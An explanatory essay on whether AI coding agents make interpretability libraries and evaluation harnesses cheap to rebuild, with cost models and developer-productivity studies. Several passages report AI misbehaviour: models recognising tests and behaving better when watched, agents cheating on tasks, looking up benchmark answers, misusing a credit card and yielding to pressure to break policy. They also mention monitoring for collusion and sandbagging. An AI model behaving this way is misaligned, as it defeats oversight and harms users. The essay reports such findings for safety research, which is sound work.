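# Whether AI coding agents make AI safety tools cheap to rebuild after paradigm shifts

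## What safety tools do and what a paradigm shift breaks

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to prevent it. Much of this work depends on safety tooling, the software researchers use to study AI systems or test their safety. Some tools examine a model's internals as it runs, and others test the model and score its behavior. All of them rest on assumptions about how models work and how people use them. Those assumptions have changed more than once since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and each time researchers have had to repair or replace tools. In 2025 several researchers argued that replacing tools now took so little work, because AI systems could write the code, that engineering could wait. On that view, durability, meaning how long a tool or a part of it stays useful as AI systems change, matters much less than it did. The opposing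 view is that code was never the main constraint. Which view fits a given tool depends largely on what the tool does and what has broken.

### An interpretability library and an evaluation harness

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. An interpretability library is software that records and alters activations so researchers can study how the model produces its output.

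TransformerLens is an open-source library of this kind. A researcher gives it the name of a model and a piece of text. The library loads the model, attaches "hooks" at fixed points in the network and runs the text through. At each hook it can copy or overwrite the activations. It returns the model's ordinary predictions and a cache of named sets of activations, such as the input to the first layer. Researchers overwrite activations to test guesses about what a layer does. If they replace one layer's activations with those from another sentence and the prediction flips, that layer probably carried something the prediction depended on.

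Raw activations are hard to read, because a single number tends to take part in many unrelated jobs. SAELens, a companion library, trains sparse autoencoders. These are small extra networks that re-describe activations as a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero at any moment, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Given a list of activations $x$, a standard sparse autoencoder computes

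$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $f$ is the list of features and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from them. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to lower

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

so that a poor reconstruction costs something and so does every active feature. The user chooses a model, a hook, a body of text and the penalty $\lambda$, and gets back an autoencoder with measures of its accuracy and sparsity. The sample run in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* expands 1,024 activations into 16,384 features and feeds the model text in stretches of 256 tokens. For a real language model, a decent autoencoder typically takes a matter of hours on one A100 graphics processor.

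An evaluation harness tests a model from the outside. It gives the model tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Each one combines a dataset of tasks and target answers, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that grades it. The user picks a model, and Inspect produces a score and a log of the run.

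In one of Inspect's two introductory examples, the solver sends each of a set of short factual questions to the model once, and the scorer has a model judge whether the reply matches the target. In the other, a hacking exercise, the solver is an agent that runs commands on a sealed-off computer and reads the results to find a hidden string, which it has up to three attempts to submit. The scorer checks whether the submission contains the string. The second solver takes a long series of actions instead of making a single call, but its scorer still checks only the final output.

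### From chat to reasoning to agents

For toolmakers, a paradigm shift is a change in model architecture, training method or use that breaks the assumptions behind existing safety tools. With chat models, the assumptions were simple, because one message went in and one answer came out, with nothing of interest in between. Reasoning models, which spread from late 2024, generate text before they answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* defines them by these internal reasoning tokens.

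Then developers gave the models tools and let them act. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. They call the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model a scaffold, which turns a text generator into a system that can book flights or edit code. One run of an agent can take thousands of steps.

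Network architectures have been changing on a separate schedule. In a standard transformer, every layer uses attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones and keeps a cache that grows with the text. Sebastian Raschka, who explains model architectures, describes hybrid models in which most layers are instead recurrent and carry a fixed-size state. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three such layers for every full-attention layer.

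In a further shift, models may come to reason in their activations without writing the reasoning out as text, though nobody knows when. Kirgis and colleagues consider written reasoning especially important to log because a model's intent often appears there before it shows in the model's actions. After such a shift, a harness would have no written reasoning to log. Some of it is already missing from logs because certain models give the harness only a summary, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*. Researchers who have a model's weights could still record its activations, but they would need interpretability libraries to learn what they can now learn by reading the text.

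### Three kinds of damage

Sometimes the code stops running. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared harness used for 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. During that work, OpenAI removed one setting from its API for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which broke several agent scaffolds. Failures like this are a nuisance, but they are easy to notice, and a programmer can usually see what to change.

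Some cases are harder. The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, requires each model connection to supply log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to a stretch of text. A harness can use these to grade a multiple-choice question by comparing the options, without the model generating any text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra always reasons first, and its interface rejects requests for token probabilities. Inspect drops the request with a warning and continues, but a scoring method that needs the probabilities can't work.

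Interpretability libraries, by contrast, break when model architectures change. Before version 3, contributors to TransformerLens had to rewrite every new architecture by hand inside the library. Larson (2026), the current maintainer, writes in the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, that support for new models lagged behind the field and requests for missing ones piled up. In the new version, the *qwen3_5 module* has to treat attention as optional in each layer, which tools for standard transformers had no reason to do.

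A tool that still runs but records the wrong thing is worse than one that stops working, because the failure is harder to notice. An earlier version of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* describes scorers as components that "evaluate the final output of solvers". The final output is nearly all there is to evaluate in a chat model's response, but it is only the last step of an agent's long run. When Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs, they found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details.

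Kirgis and colleagues measured how far a column of benchmark scores can mislead. They read the logs from a customer-service benchmark for airline agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Once they excluded those tasks, the average rate at which 13 agents succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. On tasks in which a simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This difference was visible in the logs, but the two models had about the same benchmark score.

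Autoencoders may have a version of this problem if they learned their features from stretches of a few hundred tokens, because agents often process hundreds of thousands in a run. An autoencoder trained this way will still return features late in a long run, but a researcher would have to check whether they still mean the same thing.

In the remaining kind of damage, the tool runs and records what it should, but its scores no longer support the old conclusion. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Nanda, who heads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest example. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 0% misaligned, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. The harness worked as intended, and a year earlier the same score would have been good news. To make the tests usable again, Anthropic's researchers took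 the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, and newer models have more of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

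That gap matters because its direction is not obvious. One would expect models to behave better under observation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that is consistent with this. In one test environment that tempts a model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same model cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

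Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated changed its scores little, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed them a lot, with true and false descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since the line peralice added also told the model what the benchmark measured. Either way, researchers can't correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount.

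### Ports, redesigns and the parts of the cost

How to repair a tool depends on whether there is still a reference, meaning a trusted source of correct outputs, such as the old program or its test suite. If there is, the job is a port, a rewrite that must behave as the old tool did, and the programmer can compare the new code's outputs with the reference. For example, TransformerLens 3 has a compatibility mode that processes a model's weights as version 2 did by default, and the old names for activations still work. An analysis that ran on version 2 should give the same numbers on version 3, which anyone can check.

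A redesign is a rebuild in which the right behaviour has changed, so the old tool's output is no longer the standard. For example, a new harness that reproduced Sonnet's 0% would have reproduced the fault.

Code that has stopped running mostly needs a port, while wrong records and scores that have lost their meaning call for a redesign. There are exceptions. A harness that graded by probabilities OpenAI declines to send needs a new way to grade, because no rewrite will recover them. One architecture can also require both a port and a redesign. The activations that pass between Qwen3.5's layers are the same sort of object as before, so code that copies them needs only a port. But the recurrent layers have no attention patterns, the tables showing which tokens a layer draws on, so a researcher who used to study those has to decide what to look at instead.

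Either job can go to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code in a loop with little human help. By late 2026 such agents can often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. But programming is only one step in producing a useful tool. Somebody also has to design and validate it, and other people have to adopt it. TransformerLens 3.0 illustrates all four steps.

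The design took the longest to settle. Larson describes more than a year of work on the new version, with most of the thinking done by a previous maintainer. That maintainer stepped back before the release, but Larson kept consulting them while finishing it. They supplied design knowledge, which is an understanding of what a tool should do and why it is built the way it is, including whatever nobody wrote down.

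The central decision was to stop rewriting models and instead wrap each one, as published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in a small adapter. The code is now largely adapters, which covered 48 architectures at release. Larson is building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft new ones.

Validation means gathering evidence that a tool measures what its makers claim. TransformerLens runs a suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original Hugging Face model. This is a good check that the adapter copies the model accurately, but it doesn't test whether conclusions drawn from the copied activations are true. To test those, researchers can plant a ground truth by training a known property into a model and seeing whether the tool finds it.

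Helping users move to the new version also took work. The release came with a migration guide and a layer that translates old names into new ones. Larson promised a user survey and asked people to report a bug if their old code no longer ran. Larson expects to keep the translation layer throughout version 3 but says version 4 might drop it, because it too takes effort to maintain.

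## The 2025 argument for postponing engineering work

At the start of 2025, the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka resolved not to work on any bigger project without a clear reason for doing it right away. In a post titled *You should delay engineering-heavy research in light of R&D automation*, Paleka argued that AI was taking over the programming in research faster than the thinking, so many projects were "better off as Google Docs until your AI agent intern can implement them".

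Paleka wrote about research projects in general and did not single out interpretability libraries or evaluation harnesses. But tools like these take a lot of engineering, so if the argument holds for any project, it should hold for them.

### Paleka's premises

The argument starts from the fact that implementation, turning a plan into running code, was taking people less and less time. Paleka had saved more coding time with AI every year since 2021, when OpenAI released Codex, an early code-writing model. By the end of 2024, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview could do tasks that took machine-learning researchers up to two hours. OpenAI's o3 scored about 70% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects.

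Later accounts support this premise. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, describes a growing consensus that models have gone from "sometimes useful" to "often fully autonomous", especially in software engineering. In a later discussion of research automation, David Demitri Africa counts a vetted version of SWE-bench as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. Interpretability research may have benefited too. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog reports second-hand that Nanda thinks the interpretability fellows he works with already go much faster with AI help, though another commenter there thinks AI has had a far more limited effect on software engineering.

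Paleka's next premise is that AI has improved more slowly at "soft" skills such as generating ideas. The post presents this as a personal impression, but the case for postponing only the engineering depends on it. If AI were improving as fast at choosing research questions as at coding, a researcher might as well postpone the thinking too.

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* supports thinking now and building later, since every participant expected engineering tasks to be the main driver of R&D automation over the following five years. But the researchers' descriptions also suggested that forming hypotheses and planning, though vital, take up relatively little of a project's time. Someone who gives up coding for two years may therefore struggle to fill the time with planning, particularly in a field where people often test ideas by coding them.

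Paleka answers that safety researchers usually have more half-formed ideas than time to try them, so postponing an engineering-heavy project lets them start a lighter one sooner. The argument depends on this, because waiting only helps if researchers have something else worth doing in the meantime.

The argument is based on a puzzle from space travel. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040, because propulsion improves in between. Similarly, a multi-year training run for a language model begun in 2022 would not have produced a better model than a much shorter run begun in 2024, because the earlier run would have been locked into older technology.

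Paleka admits that research software differs from an interstellar probe. Feedback comes sooner, and language models can refactor a codebase, which means restructuring the code without changing what it does. A researcher who starts a tool today can have an agent modernise it next year, whereas nobody can refit a probe after launch. Refactoring therefore weakens one reason for waiting, the fear of committing to a design too early. It also weakens the reason for making the first version good enough to last, although Paleka doesn't discuss that. The remaining argument for delay is that the same work will take less effort later.

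Paleka suggests, as a rough prior, that total coding time falls by 50% a year. An evaluation harness that needs 400 hours of programming now would need 200 next year and 100 the year after. On this argument, researchers should write down, before starting anything substantial, what they want to achieve and why they should do it this year rather than in two years, when the engineering would take a quarter of the time. The 50% figure is a guess and applies only to coding, so the saving on a whole project depends on how much of it is coding.

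### Two mistimed papers and the exceptions

Paleka applied the rule to five papers from 2024, asking whether it had been right to do each one at the time. The two that did poorly both involved a lot of engineering.

One paper reported on a competition at the SaTML conference, where teams defended language models and attacked them with prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. Most of the work went into the platform that connected the teams. The results depended heavily on what the models could do, and those models were soon out of date. Paleka thought a team could produce the same paper much more efficiently in 2026, with more relevant results.

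The other was a 56-page paper on testing AI forecasters by checking whether their predictions are consistent with each other. Good AI forecasters barely existed, so the benchmark had little immediate use. Paleka had put substantial engineering time into it and suspected that a quick 15-page paper would have been more efficient.

Paleka was happier with the timing of the other three papers. One demonstrated how to steal part of a commercial language model, one surveyed open problems in AI safety, and one found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Paleka's contribution to the first was mostly about ten pages of mathematics and algorithmic tinkering, which might have taken only days with the tools of 2025. It was still right to do it in 2024, even if waiting would have saved a lot of work, because researchers should normally report a security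 hole straight away.

Paleka concludes that half the papers were mistimed, but the verdicts on individual papers are closer to two out of five. The sample is tiny, and Paleka was judging past decisions with hindsight. The two mistimed papers are still worth comparing because they went wrong in different ways. The forecasting benchmark came too early, and the wait for good forecasters ends once they exist. The competition's results became outdated, but results from 2026 will too, so a researcher who waits for more relevant models can give the same reason for waiting again two years later.

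Paleka also lists kinds of work that should not wait:

- security research that loses value if delayed
- research that unblocks the researcher, or others, on a problem people were going to work on anyway
- projects that build important skills which won't soon be obsolete
- findings about current AI systems that influence technical or policy discussions
- demonstrations meant to get many researchers interested in a new agenda

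The last two depend on ideas spreading between people, which takes time. Paleka doubts they are worth attempting without existing credibility or a concrete plan for reaching the right audience.

These exceptions cover much of safety tooling. A harness that tests this year's models for dangerous behaviour can inform this year's policy, and an interpretability library may unblock dozens of other projects. *Automating AI safety* (2025) gives similar advice about scheduling and makes a similar exception for large projects, such as the UK AI Security Institute's ControlArena, that substantially advance the work that builds on them. The rule applies best to a tool that only one team wants, for one project.

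### Preparation that will not last

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, started from much the same expectations but gave almost the opposite advice in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top human safety researchers to overtake almost all the preparatory work people do now. Hobbhahn calls such work "bitter-lessoned", after Richard Sutton's essay on how general methods backed by more computing power keep beating hand-crafted ones. Hobbhahn still wants to do the work to gain a head start of at least a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

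Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people have already designed, with some adaptation to context. Research automation means that AI does the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. Hobbhahn thinks the AI of early 2025 could already automate many safety pipelines but probably couldn't yet automate research.

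In interpretability, once researchers have settled on a kind of feature, a model can do the repetitive work of labeling thousands of features. It can also try small variations on a sparse autoencoder. Inventing an entirely new approach is much harder to automate, partly because researchers have struggled for years to agree on how to evaluate one. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) draws a similar distinction across alignment research, scoring research areas on seven factors that include task length and the balance of creative insight against routine engineering.

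Hobbhahn's most ambitious example is evaluations. Perhaps a million "eval agents" would build and improve complex test environments around the clock, while people decided which dangers to test for. Hobbhahn thinks this could happen at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research in general, because building evaluations is a narrower skill and easier to formalise.

The clearest case for doing any of this work early is Hobbhahn's plan for trusted monitoring, in which a developer uses a model it has reason to trust to monitor one it doesn't. Before a new model arrives, researchers prepare tests for whether it would collude with other models, whether it is deliberately underperforming and whether it is badly misaligned. When it arrives, they run the tests, and if it passes, they use it in safety procedures they have already prepared. A team that waited for the new model to write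 the tests would lose time when a head start matters most, and would be relying on an untested model to write its own tests.

Hobbhahn adds that some preparation can't be rushed at any level of AI ability. Improving hardware security, changing an organisation's norms and getting a company to agree to devote scarce computing power to safety all take months or years. A commenter on the post thinks software belongs on this list too, and argues that the bottleneck was always the infrastructure for using current models, not the next model. The commenter said this infrastructure could take more than two years to set up. That estimate dates from 2025, and coding agents have shortened this kind of work more than any other.

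The research organisation Forethought considered the cases for and against waiting in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025). The paper mainly calls for speeding up AI applications that could lower the risk of catastrophe, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation and safety research. But it also acknowledges that some current work will soon be obsolete. It suggests that where people can realistically wait and have something done with little effort later, they could spend the time on other things.

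In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) warn that automation might make today's investments "trivially easy to replicate" once costs have fallen. They also warn that early work might become irrelevant because it no longer fits new systems or nobody needs it any more. Their example is the older translation software that deep learning made obsolete.

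These two worries differ because easy replication lowers a tool's price, whereas irrelevance makes it less useful. Automated coding makes it easy to copy a harness designed for chat models, but the copy will suit agents no better than the original did.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't think either worry is decisive. A short-lived lead can still be vital if it comes at a crucial time, and some early gains compound. Market forces may take a year or two to catch up, and people can choose work that markets neglect or that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input. To avoid building tools that become irrelevant, they suggest aiming at shorter horizons, which are easier to predict, and favoring general investments such as high-quality datasets over scaffolding for a particular model. Forethought still sees a case for such scaffolding if it helps during a critical period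 or speeds up the production of useful data. A speed-up of a few months could also put a safeguard in place before the danger it is meant to address. These arguments only describe what could happen, and nobody in the exchange estimates how long a lead in safety tooling lasts.

### From postponing a tool to not building it to last

With only one more premise, about what durability is for, these writers' arguments would imply that interpretability libraries and evaluation harnesses don't need to last, though none of the writers says so.

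Building a tool to last takes extra time because developers have to write tests and documentation, keep the parts separate, and make the code general enough for models that don't exist yet. The obvious benefit is not having to rebuild the tool later, but that saves less time if rebuilding gets faster. Under Paleka's prior, a harness that takes 400 hours to write now would take 100 hours to rewrite in two years. Suppose a durable design would take 150 extra hours and avoid that rewrite. The durable design would save 250 hours overall if the rewrite still took 400 hours, but it would lose 50 if the rewrite took only 100. In that case, it would be better to write a quick version and discard it when it breaks.

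The result depends on how often the harness has to be rewritten. If the disposable harness had to be rewritten after one year and again after two, the rewrites would take 200 and 100 hours, and the durable design would take 150 fewer hours overall. Frequent paradigm shifts therefore strengthen the case for a durable design, but only if it can survive them, which is far from certain. The calculation also includes only the coding work in a rebuild.

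In ordinary software, some people now take this step openly. *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing* is a developer's account of writing tools with AI instead of using open-source libraries, because "the cost equation has shifted". The developer finds it quicker to get exactly the right tool from an agent than to read someone else's code and adapt to their decisions, and worries less about maintenance now that AI can help with it. The account covers only small applications, such as programs that connect other programs. The developer also notices that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not encourage reuse. If so, disposable tools could become normal without anyone deciding that durability doesn't matter.

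Paleka comes close to this position in the remark about refactoring, but is discussing when to start a project rather than how long its code should last. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also come close when they discuss replication, but they advise choosing things that depend on more robust paradigms, which amounts to choosing durable ones. Hobbhahn accepts that most of the preparation will be short-lived, but the ideal in the 2025 post is a pipeline that researchers can plug any new model into, which requires the connection to outlast the models.

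In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Hobbhahn argues that evaluation tooling is fairly independent of model architecture, or that researchers could at least adapt it to future changes much faster than they could build it from scratch. Hobbhahn also argues that many interpretability efforts carry over at least partly to other architectures. This is a reason to build good tools now, but Hobbhahn says the argument depends heavily on the assumption that tools will carry over. That assumption rests on an expectation that the first AI able to automate AI research will still be a transformer with a lot of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

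The record so far partly supports this. Inspect kept its basic design when it went from short questions to agents, whereas TransformerLens carried over less easily until version 3. Comparing adaptation with building from scratch is also complicated, because coding agents make both faster. If adapting an old harness always takes a quarter of the time needed to build a new one, it saves only six hours once a new one takes eight. Hobbhahn also has a stake in the question, because Apollo Research is now building commercial monitoring tools. The post itself lists motivated reasoning as a risk for people in that position.

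### What waiting can cost

People learn by building things, and they don't learn the same lessons when an agent writes the code. Paleka concedes this, calling improved expertise a key product of research and recalling becoming a stronger researcher through a year of papers, including badly timed ones. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a scaffold that the organisation's alignment team built to speed up its own research and gather data on how AI does alignment research. The scaffold didn't make the researchers usefully faster, but they learned some of the ways automated research fails and now plan to study them.

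That is one team's account of its own project, but it suggests that a plan left in a document for two years can be missing things its author would have learned in the first month of building. The best reply is that researchers can learn by building more often when code takes less work to write. A researcher could have an agent write a rough version this week, find out what is wrong with the idea and throw the code away. This is a good argument for disposable prototypes and against leaving the project as a document.

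Researchers can also wait too long. A commenter on Paleka's post took it as an argument for preparing for a "final safety sprint right near the end", and worried that people might wait past the best moment without realising it. Paleka's own prior gives this worry some support, because each year of waiting saves less than the last. For the 400-hour harness, the first year saves 200 hours, the second 100 and the third 50. The harm from being late, such as having no test ready for a model that needs one, doesn't shrink in the same way, and it could grow quickly if dangerous systems arrive in the meantime. Starting too early wastes programming hours, which are getting cheaper.

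Another commenter asked whether the post argued for accelerationism, reasoning that the only work never worth postponing is work that brings advanced AI closer. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* addresses a related mistake. Some safety research has to wait for the last stage before artificial general intelligence, but that is no reason to hurry towards it, because the stage will come sooner or later and researchers can do the work then.

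A more general argument for waiting is that most safety work will happen at "crunch time", so today's contributions are marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses this claim, and the distinction in its title helps show when it holds. If humans do $H$ work beforehand and AI does $A$ later, the total might be $H + A$, in which case a very large $A$ makes $H$ negligible. If the total is closer to $H \times A$, doubling $H$ doubles the result however large $A$ becomes. Code for a safety tool looks mostly additive, since agents can write more of it on request. A correct understanding of what the tool should measure is closer to multiplicative, because everything the agents build later depends on it.

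A postponed project also needs someone to resume it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends starting long projects now so that AI agents can finish them, provided that the people running AI labs, or agents they defer to, choose to pursue them. Researchers who rely on this therefore need credibility and a widely accepted account of why the work matters. A working prototype that colleagues already use is likely to be better evidence of the work's value than a proposal.

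Postponing a tool does the most harm when other people need it. If one developer saves 200 hours by postponing a library for a year while twenty teams each spend 50 hours working around its absence, the field loses a net 800 hours. Researchers waiting for TransformerLens to support new architectures were in roughly this position. Each of those teams could now ask an agent for its own small library, and for a single experiment that may well be the best option. This works less well for an evaluation harness, because twenty teams using private harnesses can get twenty different scores for the same model.

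## How much cheaper a rebuild gets when only coding gets cheaper

The more of a rebuild is coding, the more it gains from Paleka's yearly halving. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point about processors in 1967. Speeding up one part of a computation can't save more time than that part took, so the other parts soon make up most of the total.

### Amdahl's law for a rebuild

Let the old cost of a rebuild be 1, and let $f$ be the share that went on coding. The remaining $1-f$ went on design, validation and helping people switch. If coding becomes $s$ times cheaper and nothing else changes, the new cost, as a fraction of the old, is

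$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, the first term stays where it was, so the saving can never exceed $f$.

Suppose a port and a redesign each used to take 100 person-days (the numbers are invented for illustration). Coding took 70 of those days for the port, because the old program already settled most questions about what the new one should do, but only 40 for the redesign. If coding now takes a tenth as long and the other work takes as long as before, the port falls to 30 + 7 = 37 days and the redesign to 60 + 4 = 64.

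| Coding becomes cheaper by a factor of | Port, in days | Redesign, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 65 | 80 |
| 10 | 37 | 64 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 60.4 |
| no limit | 30 | 60 |

Most of the saving comes from the first factor of 10. Going from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 saves about six more days on the port and fewer than four on the redesign. Cutting ten days from the redesigned tool's validation would save more than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) makes the same prediction about AI research, that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

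The formula assumes that faster coding doesn't change how long the other work takes, which may be wrong in either direction. Agents can shorten that work by drafting migration guides and running test suites, but they also produce more code for somebody to check. If the extra checking added five days to the redesign, it would cancel the gain from speeding up coding by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

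The same arithmetic weakens the case for disposable tools. A team that throws away its harness and redesigns it after each shift spends 64 days every time, only four of them on coding. A more durable design that saved some of the other 60 days could still be worth a good deal of extra work.

### When waiting pays

Falling costs also affect when to build. Suppose the coding would take $C$ days now, and that this falls at a continuous rate $r$, so that after $t$ years it would take $Ce^{-rt}$. Suppose too that each year without the tool costs $v$ days, perhaps because researchers have to do by hand what the tool would have done for them. The part of the cost that depends on the delay is

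$$Ce^{-rt} + vt$$

Design, validation and switching don't appear because, on these assumptions, they cost the same whenever the team starts. The total is lowest when a little more waiting would save exactly as much as it costs, which means $rCe^{-rt} = v$. Solving for $t$ gives the best delay:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{rC}{v}$$

If $rC$ is no greater than $v$, waiting never saves more than it costs, and the team should build now.

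If coding time halves each year, $r$ is about 0.69. For the redesign with 40 days of coding, $rC$ is about 28, so waiting initially saves work at a rate of 28 days a year. If the team loses 10 days a year without the tool, the best delay is about 1.5 years. If it loses 30 days a year, it should start immediately.

Even the best delay doesn't save much. In the 10-day case, the team eventually spends about 14 days on coding and loses about 15 by going without the tool, for a combined 29 days instead of 40. With the other 60 days included, the total for the redesign is 89 days instead of 100.

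A bigger problem with this case is that the redesign still takes about 74 days of work after the wait and saves only 10 days a year. It needs more than seven years of use to save as much time as it took, and paradigm shifts have come faster than that. The formula gives the best starting date for a tool that someone will definitely build. When going without a tool loses so little time that a long wait looks attractive, it may be better never to build it.

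Earlier versions of this calculation found the earliest finishing date rather than the lowest cost. In 1999, Chris Gottbrath and colleagues at the University of Arizona calculated that if computers double in speed every 18 months, a computation that would take more than about 26 months on today's machine finishes sooner if the researchers wait and buy a faster one. This is the formula above with $v$ set to 1, since each month of waiting adds one month to the total time. Andrew Kennedy's 2006 "wait calculation" did the same for the space-travel puzzle behind Paleka's argument. In both cases progress speeds up the whole job, whereas only the coding part of a rebuild gets cheaper.

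The case for waiting also weakens as coding takes less time. Once coding the redesign takes 4 days instead of 40, another year of waiting can save only two days, and a team should go ahead with any tool if it loses more than about three days a year without it. Advice to postpone a tool could have been right at the start of 2025 and wrong for the same tool in late 2026 if most of the saving had arrived by then, which depends on the real value of $s$.

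### How much cheaper coding has become

The most careful measurement of $s$ is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

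Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which makes $s$ about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In screen recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Any useful value of $s$ has to include the time spent on this supervision. The trial's value does, because the developers counted all their time on a task, including changes made after another developer had reviewed the code.

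The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Safety tooling includes both kinds of work. A harness for a single experiment is small and new, but a long-standing maintainer of TransformerLens is in much the same position as the developers in the trial.

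METR (2026) reported on a second trial in February, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The intervals are too wide to confirm a change, but the point estimates suggest that AI went from slowing the original group down to speeding it up in well under a year, at a pace close to Paleka's halving prior.

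METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so the trial was missing the kind of task on which $s$ might be 10. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

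There is better evidence about whether the agents of late 2026 succeed than about how much time they save. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

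The trend has held up well under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

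An agent with a ten-hour horizon would fail half the time on tasks of that length, and someone would have to notice the failures, so it would not save ten hours on every task. Horizons on real work may also be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, while Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not METR's own measurement, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, but those two points would have to explain a 133-fold gap.

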